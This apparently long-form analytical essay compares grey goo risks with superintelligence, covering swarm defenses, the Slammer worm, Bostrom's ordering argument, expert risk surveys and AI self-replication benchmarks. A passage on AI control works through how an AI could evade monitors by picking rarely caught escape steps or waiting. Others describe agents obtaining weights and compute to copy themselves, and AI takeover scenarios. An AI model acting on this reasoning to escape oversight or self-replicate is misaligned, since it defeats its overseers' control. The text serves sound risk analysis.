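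A swarm with a shared planner is more dangerous than one without. In *The Last Paperclip*, the AI turns its ship into a swarm that takes apart a whole solar system. Many of the individual machines are much less intelligent than the AI as a whole, so someone who examined only one might wrongly conclude that the swarm could not plan. Destroying some of the machines will not defeat the swarm, because the planner can send new instructions to the rest. Cutting the machines off from the planner would help more, but if they could still copy themselves, the defenders would then face an ordinary runaway swarm.

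The planner could be spread across many places. Bostrom suggests that advanced software agents might exchange memories and skills so freely that they formed a "functional soup" rather than a society of separate individuals. Counting their goals might then make more sense than counting their minds. A shared goal is easier to maintain on Earth than across a galaxy, because a radio signal can reach the other side of the planet in less than a tenth of a second, while getting a reply from across a galaxy might take 200,000 years.

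A narrow optimizer plans, but only within one kind of problem. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from Utrecht University, reads Omohundro as arguing that the kinds of AI that already existed would threaten anything in the way of a goal such as winning at chess. Skepticism is justified for a machine like Deep Blue, which searched for good moves but had no representation of its power supply or of the people who could switch it off, so it could not plan to protect itself. Omohundro's chess robot also has a narrow goal, but it understands roboticists, banks and computer security.

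Suppose a narrow optimizer designs nanobots to copy themselves as fast as possible, using a detailed model of chemistry but no model of people. If farmers coated their crops, it could design a nanobot that digests the coating, without waiting for one to arise by chance. It could not lie to the farmers or predict what they would try next, so they could still use defenses it had not prepared for. But each chemical defense might work only until the optimizer found a way around it.

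## Defending against a swarm and against a superior mind

Unlike a superintelligence, a mindless swarm cannot look for a way around a defense. An online essay argued from this difference that grey goo could threaten humanity's survival only if it were intelligent, so people who worry about grey goo should work on AI safety instead.

### Whether grey goo needs intelligence

The essay starts from a list of what a machine would need to copy itself in the open, much like the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's list of five capabilities. It adds that the machine's decisions could be as simple as following an instruction to go straight ahead. The argument then has four steps:

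1. Machines that copy themselves will sometimes make errors, and errors that help them spread will become common.
2. The resulting machines may do a lot of damage, but for many generations they will be stupid enough for people to switch off.
3. To wipe out a society that is defending its resources, they would have to outsmart it.
4. Only intelligent machines can do that, so the danger lies in how the machines make decisions, and methods for keeping an AI's aims in line with human aims would remove it.

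The essay illustrates the first step with a machine programmed to move 1 km west, copy itself and repeat. Its owner waits a few kilometres to the west to switch off the copies. They arrive one metre apart because a cosmic ray has deleted the "k" from "km" in one machine's instructions. On the way home, the owner meets another line of machines heading north, all descended from one with a badly made compass.

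According to the essay, the missing letter makes the machine 1,000 times fitter, but that would be true only if building a copy took almost no time. If the machine needs a day to build a copy and ten minutes to travel a kilometre, the missing letter shortens each cycle from 1,450 minutes to just over 1,440, or by less than 1 percent. Machines a metre apart would also soon compete for the same materials.

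The example shows how one small error could send replicators somewhere nobody intended, but it counts against the fourth step because none of these machines has a bad aim. An error check would have caught the missing letter, and an inspection would have caught the faulty compass. Research on giving AI systems good aims would not have helped with either.

Readers who replied to the essay mostly disputed the third step. COVID-19 did enormous harm without being able to outsmart people, and mirror bacteria would not need to outsmart people either. Computer viruses are not usually intelligent. The person who writes a virus may think hard about how to find a security flaw, but the virus may only enter the same fixed text into every input box it finds.

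Even the person who releases a virus may not understand it. Freitas and Merkle describe skilled programmers who publish viruses without releasing them, and "script kiddies", would-be hackers with little skill, who download and release them. A journalist who visited an Austrian programmer in 2004 produced a working malicious program by typing in a name and answering a few yes-or-no questions.

A designer could program cunning behavior into a swarm in advance in much the same way. One reader imagined an ant-sized machine with a deadly bite that copies itself in an hour from wood, grass, plastic or flesh. Its program tells it to breed in dark corners and to send some copies elsewhere as soon as there are a few, so that nobody finds many of them in one place. Some of the machines build small drones that scatter more. The machines don't understand that they are hiding, but that wouldn't make them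 easier to find.

Another reader suggested a replicator that could succeed without fighting or outsmarting anyone, an airborne mold that grows on every surface and uses up the carbon dioxide in the air until the planet freezes. Going by Freitas's figures, this would probably take longer than it sounds. The air contains about a kilogram of carbon for every square metre of the Earth's surface, and the oceans contain about 70 times as much dissolved carbon, some of which would escape into the air as the mold removed carbon dioxide from it.

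In response, the author conceded that replicators could be catastrophic without AI, but maintained that they could not be *existential*, meaning able to eliminate humanity, unless they had some kind of intelligence that could defeat countermeasures. A reader objected that no countermeasures exist. In a fast outbreak, almost everyone might be dead within days of the first sign of trouble, and the survivors in submarines or on the space station would depend on outside supplies.

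The concession undermines most of the essay's practical advice. If a mindless swarm could kill billions of people, defenses against it are worth studying even if some people would survive. The rest of the argument depends on what counts as outsmarting. If the designer's planning counts, grey goo does require intelligence, but a human can provide it. If only the machines' own thinking counts, the third step fails whenever a fixed plan works faster than people can respond.

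### The Slammer worm

A computer worm called Slammer came close to testing the claim about speed. A worm is a program that copies itself across a network without anyone opening a file. Slammer appeared on 25 January 2003 and was only 376 bytes long. A flaw in Microsoft's database software allowed a single message to make a computer run the worm. The infected computer then sent the same message to random addresses as fast as its connection allowed.

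The number of computers infected by the Slammer worm at first doubled every 8.5 seconds. At that rate, one infected computer would become 75,000 in less than two and a half minutes. Growth slowed after about three minutes, partly because the worm's own traffic was clogging the network, but Slammer still reached about 90 percent of the vulnerable computers within ten minutes and infected at least 75,000. It carried no instructions to damage anything, but its traffic put cash machines out of service, disrupted flights and left emergency dispatchers near Seattle working on paper.

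Nobody could have organized a response in ten minutes, but people contained the worm over the following hours. Network operators blocked its messages, which were easy to recognize because they all used the same port number. Restarting a computer removed the worm, which existed only in memory, and installing a patch that Microsoft had released six months earlier prevented reinfection.

Slammer could not switch to another port, look for a second flaw or save itself to disk. It also had a faulty random number generator, which kept many copies from trying large parts of the internet, and no copy could detect or repair the fault. A human intruder could have done all of these things within a day.

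The worm therefore supports the claim that a fast replicator can succeed before anyone responds, but it could infect only computers with one particular flaw, well under 1 percent of those online. A swarm that ate living things might have far more to feed on, and a destroyed forest can't be restored by restarting it, as an infected computer can. If the first wave did most of the damage, it would hardly matter that the machines had no other method of attack. A physical swarm would spread more slowly than the worm, however. Freitas's minimum replication time of 100 seconds is about 12 times Slammer's doubling time, even before heat and distance slow the machines down.

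In *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*, Kurzweil took some comfort from people's relative success against software viruses. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he added that people would respond far more seriously to a replicator that could kill on a large scale. That is probably true once an outbreak has begun. But the Slammer worm is not very reassuring about whether people will prepare, because the owners of tens of thousands of computers had ignored a free patch for six months.

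### How many defenders it takes

The hardest case Freitas considered is an attack in two phases. The swarm first copies itself as quietly as possible, then stops copying and does nothing but destroy. During the first phase, he argued, defenders with equally good technology have three advantages:

- Preparation: they can build large numbers of defensive machines in advance and put them where they might need them.
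- Efficiency: the swarm has to copy itself and avoid attack at the same time, while the defenders only have to attack.
- Leverage: it takes less time, energy and material to wreck a complicated machine than to build one. One small bomb can destroy a large bomb factory.

Once the swarm stops copying itself and starts destroying, only preparation remains fully effective, so it is much better to find the swarm early. Waste heat should limit the defenders less than the swarm, because disabling a nanobot should take far less energy than building one.

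Freitas also gave a condition for stopping a swarm from growing:

D ≥ (k/τ) × S

Here D is the mass of the defensive machines, S is the mass of the swarm, τ is the swarm's replication time, and k is the time a defender needs to find and destroy one member of the swarm. The swarm adds S/τ kilograms every second, and the defenders remove D/k, assuming each defender weighs as much as the machine it destroys. The condition is met when the defenders remove mass at least as fast as the swarm adds it.

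Suppose a one-tonne swarm has a replication time of 1,000 seconds, and each defender needs 100 seconds to find and destroy a nanobot. The swarm adds a kilogram per second, so 100 kilograms of defenders can hold it constant. Fifty kilograms would only slow its growth. Two hundred kilograms would eliminate it in less than 12 minutes, because the swarm makes fewer copies as it shrinks. But if the defenders arrived an hour late, the swarm would have grown to 37 tonnes, and it would take 3.7 tonnes of defenders to hold it constant.

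Freitas preferred defenders that could not copy themselves. Kurzweil quotes his suggestion that factories could produce more of them when an attack began. The same example shows how many factories this might take. Suppose there are no defenders in stock, but each factory starts making a kilogram of them per hour when someone detects the one-tonne swarm, and the defenders reach it immediately. Just over 360 factories would be enough to destroy the swarm eventually, and 720 would do so in 28 minutes. If the factories started an hour late, destroying the swarm would take more than 13,000 of them. Constant production can therefore beat exponential growth, but only if it starts early.

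Freitas expected the time k to be much shorter than the replication time, but k includes the search, and the last few nanobots would be harder to find than the first. If the search time doubles each time the swarm halves, the mass of defenders needed stays the same until they have destroyed every nanobot.

### Checking every cell

Early detection might require an enormous amount of surveillance. In one example, Freitas calculated that about 5 trillion nanobots, weighing 42 grams in total, could kill a person in one second by drilling through tissue. A milligram of them would need about 60 years. If 100 billion monitoring nanobots checked every cell in the body once a day, they would find that milligram within about a thousandth of a second.

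This is less comforting than it looks, because Freitas assumed that the nanobots kill by destroying a tenth of the body. An attacker could instead have them carry poison, and a milligram of botulinum toxin can kill several people.

He then extended the idea to the whole biosphere, apart from bacteria. Checking every cell about once a year would take some 10²¹ monitors, which together would fill about 1,000 cubic metres and use 10 billion watts, roughly 0.1 percent of the power people were generating at the time. If a single nanobot began copying itself every 1,000 seconds inside living cells, the monitors would probably find one of its descendants after about three hours. By then there would be some 30,000 nanobots, with a combined weight of less than a millionth of a gram.

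Such a network could also expose an attack that satellites would miss. Kurzweil estimated how fast an attack like the one Finney had imagined could proceed, with nanobots spreading around the world before they multiply rapidly. If they used only one part in 10¹⁵ of the biosphere's carbon, or about a kilogram, while spreading, fifty doublings of 100 seconds each would then use up the rest in about 90 minutes. The heat would probably burn much of the biosphere first, but that would not save anyone. If the kilogram consisted of nanobots one micrometre in radius, hidden in the cells that Freitas's monitors check, the monitors would run into nearly 4 million of them every second.

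Chemistry might provide a cheaper defense. In *A Proposal to Evaluate the Possibility of “Thermal Censorship”*, Freitas suggested testing whether the reactions for building diamond work reliably only at very low temperatures. In his simulations, these reactions were extremely reliable at about 80 K, but several critical steps might produce the wrong structure at room temperature. A factory could refrigerate the equipment that places atoms, but a nanobot in the open would be at the temperature of its surroundings. Freitas thought it would be too small to carry the spare production lines or error checks it would need. If he is right, diamond nanobots could not replicate out of control, although the argument would not apply to replicators made of other materials.

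### The danger of the shield

A network of 10²¹ monitoring machines that enter every plant and animal cell on Earth would itself be worrying. The machines would check about 10¹⁹ cells per second. Even if they mistook a healthy cell for an infected one only once in 10¹⁵ checks, they would raise about 10,000 false alarms every second. Defenders that acted on each alarm would continually attack healthy organisms.

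In late 2000, Bill Joy responded to Freitas's work by calling a defensive shield "so outlandishly dangerous that I can't imagine we would attempt to deploy it". Freitas and Merkle answered that blocking the development of defenses would be worse. They argued that a ban would fail and would slow responsible groups more than irresponsible ones. They quoted Glenn Reynolds, who linked a British ban on private rocket experiments in 1875 to the German missiles that later hit London. The history is more complicated, since the ban left the British government free to build rockets for nearly seventy years. Their reply also misses part of Joy's point, because a country could develop a shield and still decide it was too dangerous to switch on.

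Joy particularly feared that the shield might attack the living things it was supposed to protect, as an immune system does in an autoimmune disease. Kurzweil replied that nobody would be better off without an immune system, even though it can cause such diseases. The comparison supports having some defense, but it understates the risk of a global one. Human immune systems evolved over a very long time, and the species survived even though countless individuals died when their immune systems failed. The Earth has only one biosphere, and a faulty shield could damage all of it at once.

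The risk would be greater if the defenders could copy themselves. Kurzweil (2006) describes a debate with Freitas in which he accepted that factories and non-copying defenders would work in the early stages, but thought that only a self-replicating defensive swarm, or blue goo, could keep up as hostile nanobots became more intelligent. An attacker who took control of blue goo would have less to do, because it would already have spread through the biosphere. In an imaginary conversation in *The Singularity Is Near*, Charles Darwin points out that a hacker could tell it to replicate without end. Kurzweil answers only that people will have to be careful, then calls software security the decisive issue.

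One safeguard, which Ralph Merkle called the "broadcast architecture", is to broadcast the instructions for copying from a central source instead of storing them in the machines. If the source stopped transmitting, the defending machines could not multiply. But anyone who took control of the source would control the whole swarm, and Kurzweil notes that someone could alter the machines to keep the instructions and pass them on.

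Simple factories could defeat the swarm in the earlier example, so there is little reason to accept the extra danger of self-replicating defenders against an insect-level opponent. Kurzweil's case for such defenders depends largely on an opponent intelligent enough to adapt to the defense.

### Measures against a greater intelligence

Kurzweil thought technical defenses could contain grey goo as long as people kept improving them. The broadcast architecture works because the nanobots are too stupid to get around it, but an intelligent machine could. He concluded that no purely technical strategy would work against AI, because a greater intelligence "will always find a way to circumvent" what a lesser one has devised.

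His alternative was to encourage liberty, tolerance and respect for knowledge, in the hope that AI systems would absorb these values as they became part of society. He also wanted AI to develop step by step in an open market, where people could reject any product they disliked. He admitted that this approach was vague. The approach might make a dangerous system less likely, but it offers no way to stop one.

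A large enough disadvantage in position can outweigh superior intelligence. The best chess program in the world would lose to a competent beginner if it started with only a king, and no one, however intelligent, can pick a lock they can't reach. Current proposals for controlling AI try to keep the system at such a disadvantage. The system would run on isolated computers, with access only to what its task requires. People or a weaker but more trusted AI would check what it does, and testers would see how it behaves when it seems to have a chance to break the rules. Someone would always be able to switch it off.

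Freitas's three advantages apply here too, at least while the system remains on its makers' computers. The makers can prepare, because they choose its hardware and permissions before it runs. They have efficiency, because the system has to do its job while hiding any plan of its own, whereas the monitor only has to watch. They also have leverage, because switching a system off is much easier than building it.

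Intelligence weakens all three. Suppose an AI needs 20 steps to escape, and a monitor has a 20 percent chance of catching each one. If the chances are independent, the AI will succeed about once in 87 attempts. A swarm that chooses its steps at random might face odds like these. But an AI that can predict the monitor will choose steps the monitor usually misses. If it can find 20 steps that each carry only a 1 percent risk, it will succeed 82 percent of the time. If it can't find them, it can behave well and wait for a better opportunity.

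A superintelligence may also be able to avoid the technical measures altogether. Someone has to read what an isolated computer produces, and Bostrom worried that a superintelligence might persuade that person to let it out. Its makers could restrict it to answers they can check completely, such as mathematical proofs that a simple program verifies. This would make manipulation much harder, but it would also rule out most of what people want a superintelligence to do.

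Kurzweil's claim is therefore most convincing for a system far more capable than its overseers, with broad access to the world and plenty of time to look for a weakness. The control proposals are mainly meant for systems whose tricks people can still anticipate. Many supporters hope to use the time this gains to learn how to build AI systems that wouldn't try to escape even if they could. But a monitor that catches one system may miss the next, more capable one, so overseers will have to retest their defenses each time. By contrast, a reliable way to destroy a swarm that could not evolve would keep working until someone built a different swarm.

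## Which threat comes first, and nanobots as a tool of superintelligence

A superintelligence with good aims might be the best defense against a runaway swarm. In 2003, Bostrom used this idea to argue that superintelligence should come before nanotechnology. He reasoned that if superintelligence is feasible, someone will probably build it eventually, so people will have to face its risks anyway. If they build it first and it turns out well, it can protect them from nanotechnology. If nanotechnology comes first, they have to survive it without that help and then still face the risks of superintelligence. He concluded that the way to minimize the overall risk was to build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

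He was thinking of people who use advanced nanotechnology for war or terrorism rather than of a grey goo accident.

### The order argument in numbers

The argument needs four probabilities:

- a, the chance that superintelligence causes a catastrophe if it comes first;
- r, the chance that nanotechnology then causes one, with a superintelligence there to help;
- n, the chance that nanotechnology causes a catastrophe if it comes first;
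- b, the chance that superintelligence then causes one.

The total risks are

superintelligence first: a + (1 − a) × r

nanotechnology first: n + (1 − n) × b

The second part of each sum counts only the cases in which people survive the first technology. The table uses invented figures of 10 percent for a and 5 percent for n, and r is zero except in the last row.

| Assumption | Superintelligence first | Nanotechnology first |
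|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence is equally dangerous in either order (b = 10%) | 10% | 14.5% |
| Coming second halves the danger from superintelligence (b = 5%) | 10% | 9.75% |
| Nanotechnology makes superintelligence more dangerous (b = 15%) | 10% | 19.25% |
| Superintelligence makes nanotechnology more dangerous (b = 10%, r = 10%) | 19% | 14.5% |

Bostrom's argument, in the first row, assumes that a superintelligence that does no harm itself will also remove the danger from nanotechnology. Bostrom expected the first superintelligence to quickly develop molecular manufacturing, along with weapons that could probably disarm a nuclear power. People would therefore still get nanotechnology soon after superintelligence, and r would be low only if whoever controlled the new weapons used them well.

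The first row also assumes that b equals a. If b is lower, facing nanotechnology first can be safer. With the table's figures, the two orders are equally risky when b is 5.3 percent, so coming second would have to reduce the risk from superintelligence by nearly half. If n were only 1 percent, a reduction of about a tenth would be enough.

People who had survived nanotechnology would probably have set up inspections, treaties and monitoring networks, and could use some of these to watch AI laboratories. But molecular manufacturing would also produce very powerful computers. If these made superintelligence cheap enough for many more groups to build, it would be harder to police, and b could be higher than a.

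### What a delay could buy

Putting superintelligence first may mean building it sooner, with less time to make it safe. *How do AI timelines affect existential risk*, a student report from 2022, tries to estimate the added risk. It assumes that a superintelligence built immediately would have a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of safety research would reduce this chance by one percentage point. The report calls both numbers very uncertain.

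Waiting a year would then reduce the risk by one percentage point. The delay would add very little risk from natural disasters such as asteroid strikes, which the report puts at one chance in 10,000 per century. Even the risks from other new technologies, which the report estimates at about 8 percent in total for the century, average less than 0.1 percentage points per year.

An average is misleading here, though, because most of the danger from a new weapon comes when it arrives. Suppose nanotechnology carries a 5 percent risk, and superintelligence developed after it would carry 10 percent. Developing superintelligence first would lower the total risk by 4.5 points. If each year of safety research lowers the risk from superintelligence by one point, this would be worth doing only if it meant giving up less than four and a half years of that research.

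A delay is also useful only if people use it to prepare. Betz's *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* (2017) maps an argument from Bostrom's later book that society will not prepare seriously until a large research effort is under way. If so, starting the research early and going slowly would be better than starting it late.

People could also change the order by slowing nanotechnology down instead of hurrying AI. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, had already proposed the general policy of holding back dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, which he called differential technological development.

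Since then, it has become largely clear that AI will come first. Hundreds of millions of people use AI systems, while the best mechanosynthesis experiments place carbon atoms two at a time. Human engineers are unlikely to produce advanced nanotechnology in the next few years, so slowing AI down by a few years would probably not let nanotechnology overtake it. The argument about order therefore gives little reason to hurry AI development now, even if Bostrom was right about which technology should come first.

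### How Bostrom's view changed

Bostrom kept his preferred order in his 2014 book. According to *Superintelligence* (2020), a blog summary of one chapter, he reasoned that superintelligence would reduce the risks from nanotechnology but not the other way around. But he had become less enthusiastic about developing superintelligence quickly. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a set of reading-group notes on the book, he thought the risk of waiting without AI was low compared with the risk of creating it. This was a large part of why he thought fast progress in computer hardware was undesirable.

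In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), he made a new case for speed that depends mainly on disease and aging, which kill most of the 170,000 people who die every day. He considered only the interests of people already alive. Suppose they have 40 years left on average, but would have 1,400 if a superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Launching it immediately would increase their life expectancy if

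(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where x is the chance that it kills everyone. This holds for any x below about 97 percent. If superintelligence could add only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

Bostrom has since said that the 97 percent is not meant as an acceptable level of risk, because this first model leaves out too much. His later models include the option of waiting while safety research continues. For many settings of these models, the best course is to reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. Unless the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow, the best delay is usually less than ten years.

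In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. The calculation gives no weight to people not yet born, though most people care about them. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that humanity might rationally accept a risk of a few percent, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept more. Better safety techniques could encourage such people to launch a system they would otherwise have held back.

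So Bostrom has neither withdrawn nor updated his argument about order. When he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, he said he had planned to ask which timing would minimize the risk of extinction. He left that question for future work, which he said might never get done.

### How experts have compared the risks

In July 2008, participants at a conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford guessed the chances of various disasters before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, reported these medians:

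| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| The worst nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |

Respondents thought nanotechnology weapons were as likely as AI to cause extinction, and ten times as likely as a nanotechnology accident. Grey goo fits best under accidents, although a weapon could also copy itself. Others at the time also worried more about deliberate misuse than accidents. Phoenix and Treder (2008), in *Nanotechnology as global catastrophic risk*, traced the danger of molecular manufacturing mainly to its availability and misuse, and Bostrom (2009) warned of weapons that could be far more powerful than thermonuclear bombs.

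The figures for AI are the same for a billion deaths as for extinction. This suggests that many respondents expected an AI that could kill a billion people to go on and kill everyone.

These medians would strongly support the order argument, but the survey deserves little weight. Weapons and accidents together give nanotechnology a risk of about 5.5 percent, against 5 percent for AI. On these figures, facing nanotechnology first would be the worse choice even if it made superintelligence perfectly safe. However, the respondents were not asked to assume either order. Sandberg and Bostrom don't report how many people responded, and they advise readers to treat the results with caution. They also left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero.

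Later estimates mostly concern AI alone. *How do AI timelines affect existential risk* cites surveys from 2014 and 2016 and the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates in his book *The Precipice* (2020). A forecasting tournament followed in 2022, and a much larger survey of AI researchers in 2023. The tournament included superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events.

| Estimate | Number of people | Risk from AI | Separate figure for nanotechnology |
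|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford conference, 2008 | Not given | 5% | Yes |
| Expert survey, published in 2014 | 170 | 18% (average) | No |
| AI researchers, 2016 | 352 | 5% | No |
| Ord, 2020 | 1 | 10% | No |
| Forecasting tournament, 2022 | 80 experts and 89 superforecasters | 3% for AI experts, 0.38% for superforecasters | No |
| AI researchers, 2023 | 2,778 | 5% | No |

The rows are not strictly comparable. Some forecasters estimated the chance of extinction by 2100, while the surveyed AI researchers estimated the chance of an extremely bad outcome once machines can do people's jobs. Not everyone answered every question.

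Surveys about AI unsurprisingly do not mention nanotechnology. Ord's omission is more revealing, because he compared many kinds of risk and still gave nanotechnology no figure of its own. It would have to fall under his estimate of 1 in 50 for other human-made risks. If nanotechnology accounted for all of that risk, the order argument would fail once AI's coming second reduced the danger from AI from 10 percent to 8.2 percent.

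None of this shows that experts have examined nanotechnology and found it safe. It still appears alongside bioweapons and drone swarms on lists of technologies that advanced AI might help people develop. But the only direct comparison in the table is an informal poll from 2008.

### Nanobots as an instrument

Meanwhile, nanobots took on a new role in arguments about AI, as a weapon that a superintelligence might build. In "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" (2022), Yudkowsky imagined a superintelligence designing "diamondoid bacteria" that live on sunlight and elements from the air, spread through the atmosphere, hide in people's bloodstreams and attack at a set time. He offered this as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, so a real one might choose a more effective method.

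Yudkowsky's machines would use the same resources as the airborne dust Freitas described. The dust does its damage by multiplying until it blocks the sun, which makes it visible, but Yudkowsky's machines could stop multiplying while they were still hard to detect. They would not need to understand the plan, because the superintelligence would have worked it out when it designed them.

A superintelligence that wanted people out of the way would have a reason to build runaway nanobots. This answers Drexler's argument that nobody would have one, but it does not answer the chemical objections. A superintelligence might find solutions that chemists have missed, but it would still need experiments to test them. Much of the trouble that Moriarty's group had with diamond came from preparing and repairing the equipment. Better reasoning could reduce the number of experiments, but each one would still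 take time.

The phrase itself has not helped Yudkowsky's case. It is not an established scientific term, and he seems to have coined it in a 2021 social media post. Émile Torres, a critic of AI risk, called the idea "patently ridiculous" and treated it as a reason to dismiss the whole subject.

In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that we can predict losing to a superintelligence without predicting which weapons it would use, just as someone playing a strong chess program can predict defeat without predicting the moves. In their illustrative story, an AI first uses people and an engineered disease, and more exotic technology comes later.

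Bostrom says they regard superintelligence as almost certain doom, and they want a worldwide ban on advanced AI. Yudkowsky writes in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, a page on the book's website, that he spent several years trying to create AI as quickly as possible before he recognized that making it safe would take separate work. If his present view is right, the order hardly matters. With a 95 percent risk from superintelligence and a 5 percent risk from nanotechnology, the total risk is 95 percent if superintelligence comes first and 95.25 percent if nanotechnology does. Only making superintelligence safer, or not building it, would reduce the risk much.

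### Whether an AI would need nanobots

Many people who worry about AI think the argument over nanobots is beside the point. In an online debate about the chemistry, one commenter asked only whether an AI could kill people and whether it could then manage without human labor. The commenter thought an AI could obviously replace human labor without nanotechnology, because a few billion robots as capable as people could run mines, power stations and chip factories. On this view, it would not matter whether the AI's machines could also outcompete microbes in rocks under the seafloor. Another commenter suggested dropping the word "nanotechnology" and asking what an AI could do with synthetic biology and ordinary chip-making.

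Grey goo has to do everything for itself in the open, whereas an AI could use existing factories and persuade or pay people to run them. This difference is a good reply to anyone who thinks the case for worrying about AI fails if diamondoid bacteria can't be built.

Nanobots could still affect how fast an AI took over. An AI that killed everyone while it still needed people to run the power stations would soon lose power. Until it could replace them, it would have a strong reason to keep them alive, and they would have time to discover its plans. The first commenter accepted this and asked whether nanotechnology could greatly shorten the period of dependence.

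Suppose an AI needs its workforce of machines to grow a thousandfold, which takes about ten doublings, and people have a 5 percent chance each month of discovering its plans and stopping it.

| Time to double | Time to grow a thousandfold | Chance that nobody stops it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year (ordinary robots and factories) | 10 years | 0.2% |
| 1 month (very fast factories) | 10 months | 60% |
| 1 day (microscopic factories) | 10 days | 98% |

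The doubling times are illustrations, not forecasts. If chemistry rules out the last row, the AI needs either a much slower plan or one that people would not want to stop.

The second possibility weakens this reassurance, because an AI would not have to hide a workforce that people were glad to build. Companies might order the robots because they were profitable, and governments might order them because their rivals had. By the time anyone wanted to reverse this, switching the machines off could be very costly. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, points out that people already let software trade shares and guide missiles, and that even a large social network would be hard to turn off because powerful interests depend on it. Slow growth gives people more chances to intervene, but this helps only if they are willing to do so.

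### Danger without a rebellion

The physicist Michael Nielsen thinks the usual debate focuses too much on whether an AI would escape human control. In his view, the basic danger is the power a superintelligence would give whoever directed it, whether a person or the machine itself.

Nielsen begins by asking, as Bostrom had, whether nature allows some cheap, easily made technology that could kill nearly everyone. He calls such a technology a "recipe for ruin". Nobody knows of one yet, but he considers engineered viruses and mirror bacteria plausible candidates. A superintelligence that sped up science could find such a recipe sooner and help people who now lack the necessary skill to use it.

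Makers of AI systems can train them to refuse dangerous requests. Nielsen expects this protection to be unstable because armies, open-source developers and others will disagree about what to refuse, and people can often remove the safeguards cheaply. He argues that a deep understanding of nature can be used for both good and harm, just as quantum mechanics led to both modern electronics and nuclear weapons.

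A person could also ask an obedient machine to design grey goo. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) includes nanotechnology among the fields where growing knowledge creates this problem. In Bostrom's order argument, r could therefore be large even if every superintelligence did as its owner wished. Suppose 100 groups each have a superintelligence, and each group has a one in a thousand chance per year of using it to cause a catastrophe. Without any defense, the chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years is 63 percent, compared with 1 percent if only one group has a superintelligence.

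Nielsen thinks the best objection is that there would be defenses, which superintelligences would help to build. People have usually dealt with dangerous inventions as problems appeared, and he expects this to keep working in the short term. But he doubts that institutions could keep up with sudden advances, and defense may be harder than attack. Experts can also misjudge what is physically possible. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, gives the example of the American hydrogen bomb test of 1954, which released the energy of 15 megatons of TNT when its designers had expected 6.

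Nielsen concludes that people who find a machine rebellion implausible should not assume that superintelligence is safe. Nielsen also concludes that work on making AI obedient may do harm, because it makes AI easier to sell and so speeds up the development of dangerous capabilities.

The first conclusion is sound. The second depends on how much the work speeds AI up and on what would happen without it. Nielsen accepts that a machine might escape control, but says this is not fundamental to whether superintelligence threatens humanity. That undervalues control, since a machine that nobody could control might cause a catastrophe by itself. Governments can try to limit who owns an obedient superintelligence and punish those who misuse it, but neither measure can stop one that has already overpowered them.

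## AI programs that copy themselves and act in numbers

Today's AI agents are language models (programs trained on vast amounts of text) that someone has given a task and tools such as a web browser. A company can run thousands of agents from the same model at once. Unlike grey goo, which would exist in enormous numbers but be unable to plan, each agent can make a plan, notice when the plan fails and try another. But nobody has shown that any of them meets Bostrom's definition of a superintelligence, which could be dangerous even if there were only one.

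Such agents could become numerous if people launch many of them, which already happens routinely, or if an agent copies itself.

### What a program needs to copy itself

An AI model consists mainly of its *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts, which are stored in very large files. To set up a copy of itself that its owner doesn't control, an agent needs those files, a computer powerful enough to run the model, and either money to rent the computer or stolen access to it. It also has to keep the copy running after people start looking for it. Companies guard the weights of their best models, but anyone can download an open-weight model, so an agent that runs on one can download its own weights.

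If a large model's weights take up a terabyte, they are more than 2 billion times the size of the Slammer worm, and sending them over a connection of one gigabit per second takes over two hours. Slammer could run on an ordinary office computer, whereas a large model needs several specialized chips. If the world had ten million suitable chips and each copy needed eight, 1.25 million copies could run at once. One program could reach that number in about 20 doublings, but it would have to displace every other user of those chips, who would notice.

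A program needs far less ability to copy itself than a nanobot in the open, because it runs on computers that people have already built and keep supplied with electricity, while the nanobot would have to build its own body from the matter and energy around it. However, the number of copies cannot exceed what existing computers can hold, unless the program also controls the factories that make more. It may also have to pay for the hardware. If the hardware for each copy costs $400 a day to rent, a copy must earn or steal $400 a day to keep running, and $800 a day to support a second copy as well.

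### Tests of self-replication

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests whether models can do the separate parts of this job. In April 2025 it published RepliBench, 20 families of tasks that cover obtaining money and computing power, getting hold of a model's weights, setting up a copy on another computer, and keeping it there. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models tested, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 families. On the hardest versions of the tasks, the number of families fell to nine. The models struggled to pass computing companies' identity checks and to set up copies that would last.

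In December 2025 the institute reported that models' success rate on its self-replication tasks had risen from under 5 percent to over 60 percent in two years. It cautioned that these were simplified tests in controlled conditions, and that models were unlikely to succeed in the real world. One reason is that an agent has to complete every stage. If there were four stages and an agent had a 60 percent chance at each, it would complete all four 13 percent of the time. Its chance would be higher if it could retry, and lower if its failures alerted somebody. The institute tested models from 2025 or earlier, so its results probably understate what newer ones can do.

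Copying is much easier when the surroundings provide everything a program needs, as the reservoir of parts did for von Neumann's machine. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported testing agents based on two open-weight models, giving them access to their own files and to a computer that could run them. When told to copy themselves, one succeeded in 50 percent of trials and the other in 90 percent.

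### The attack on Hugging Face

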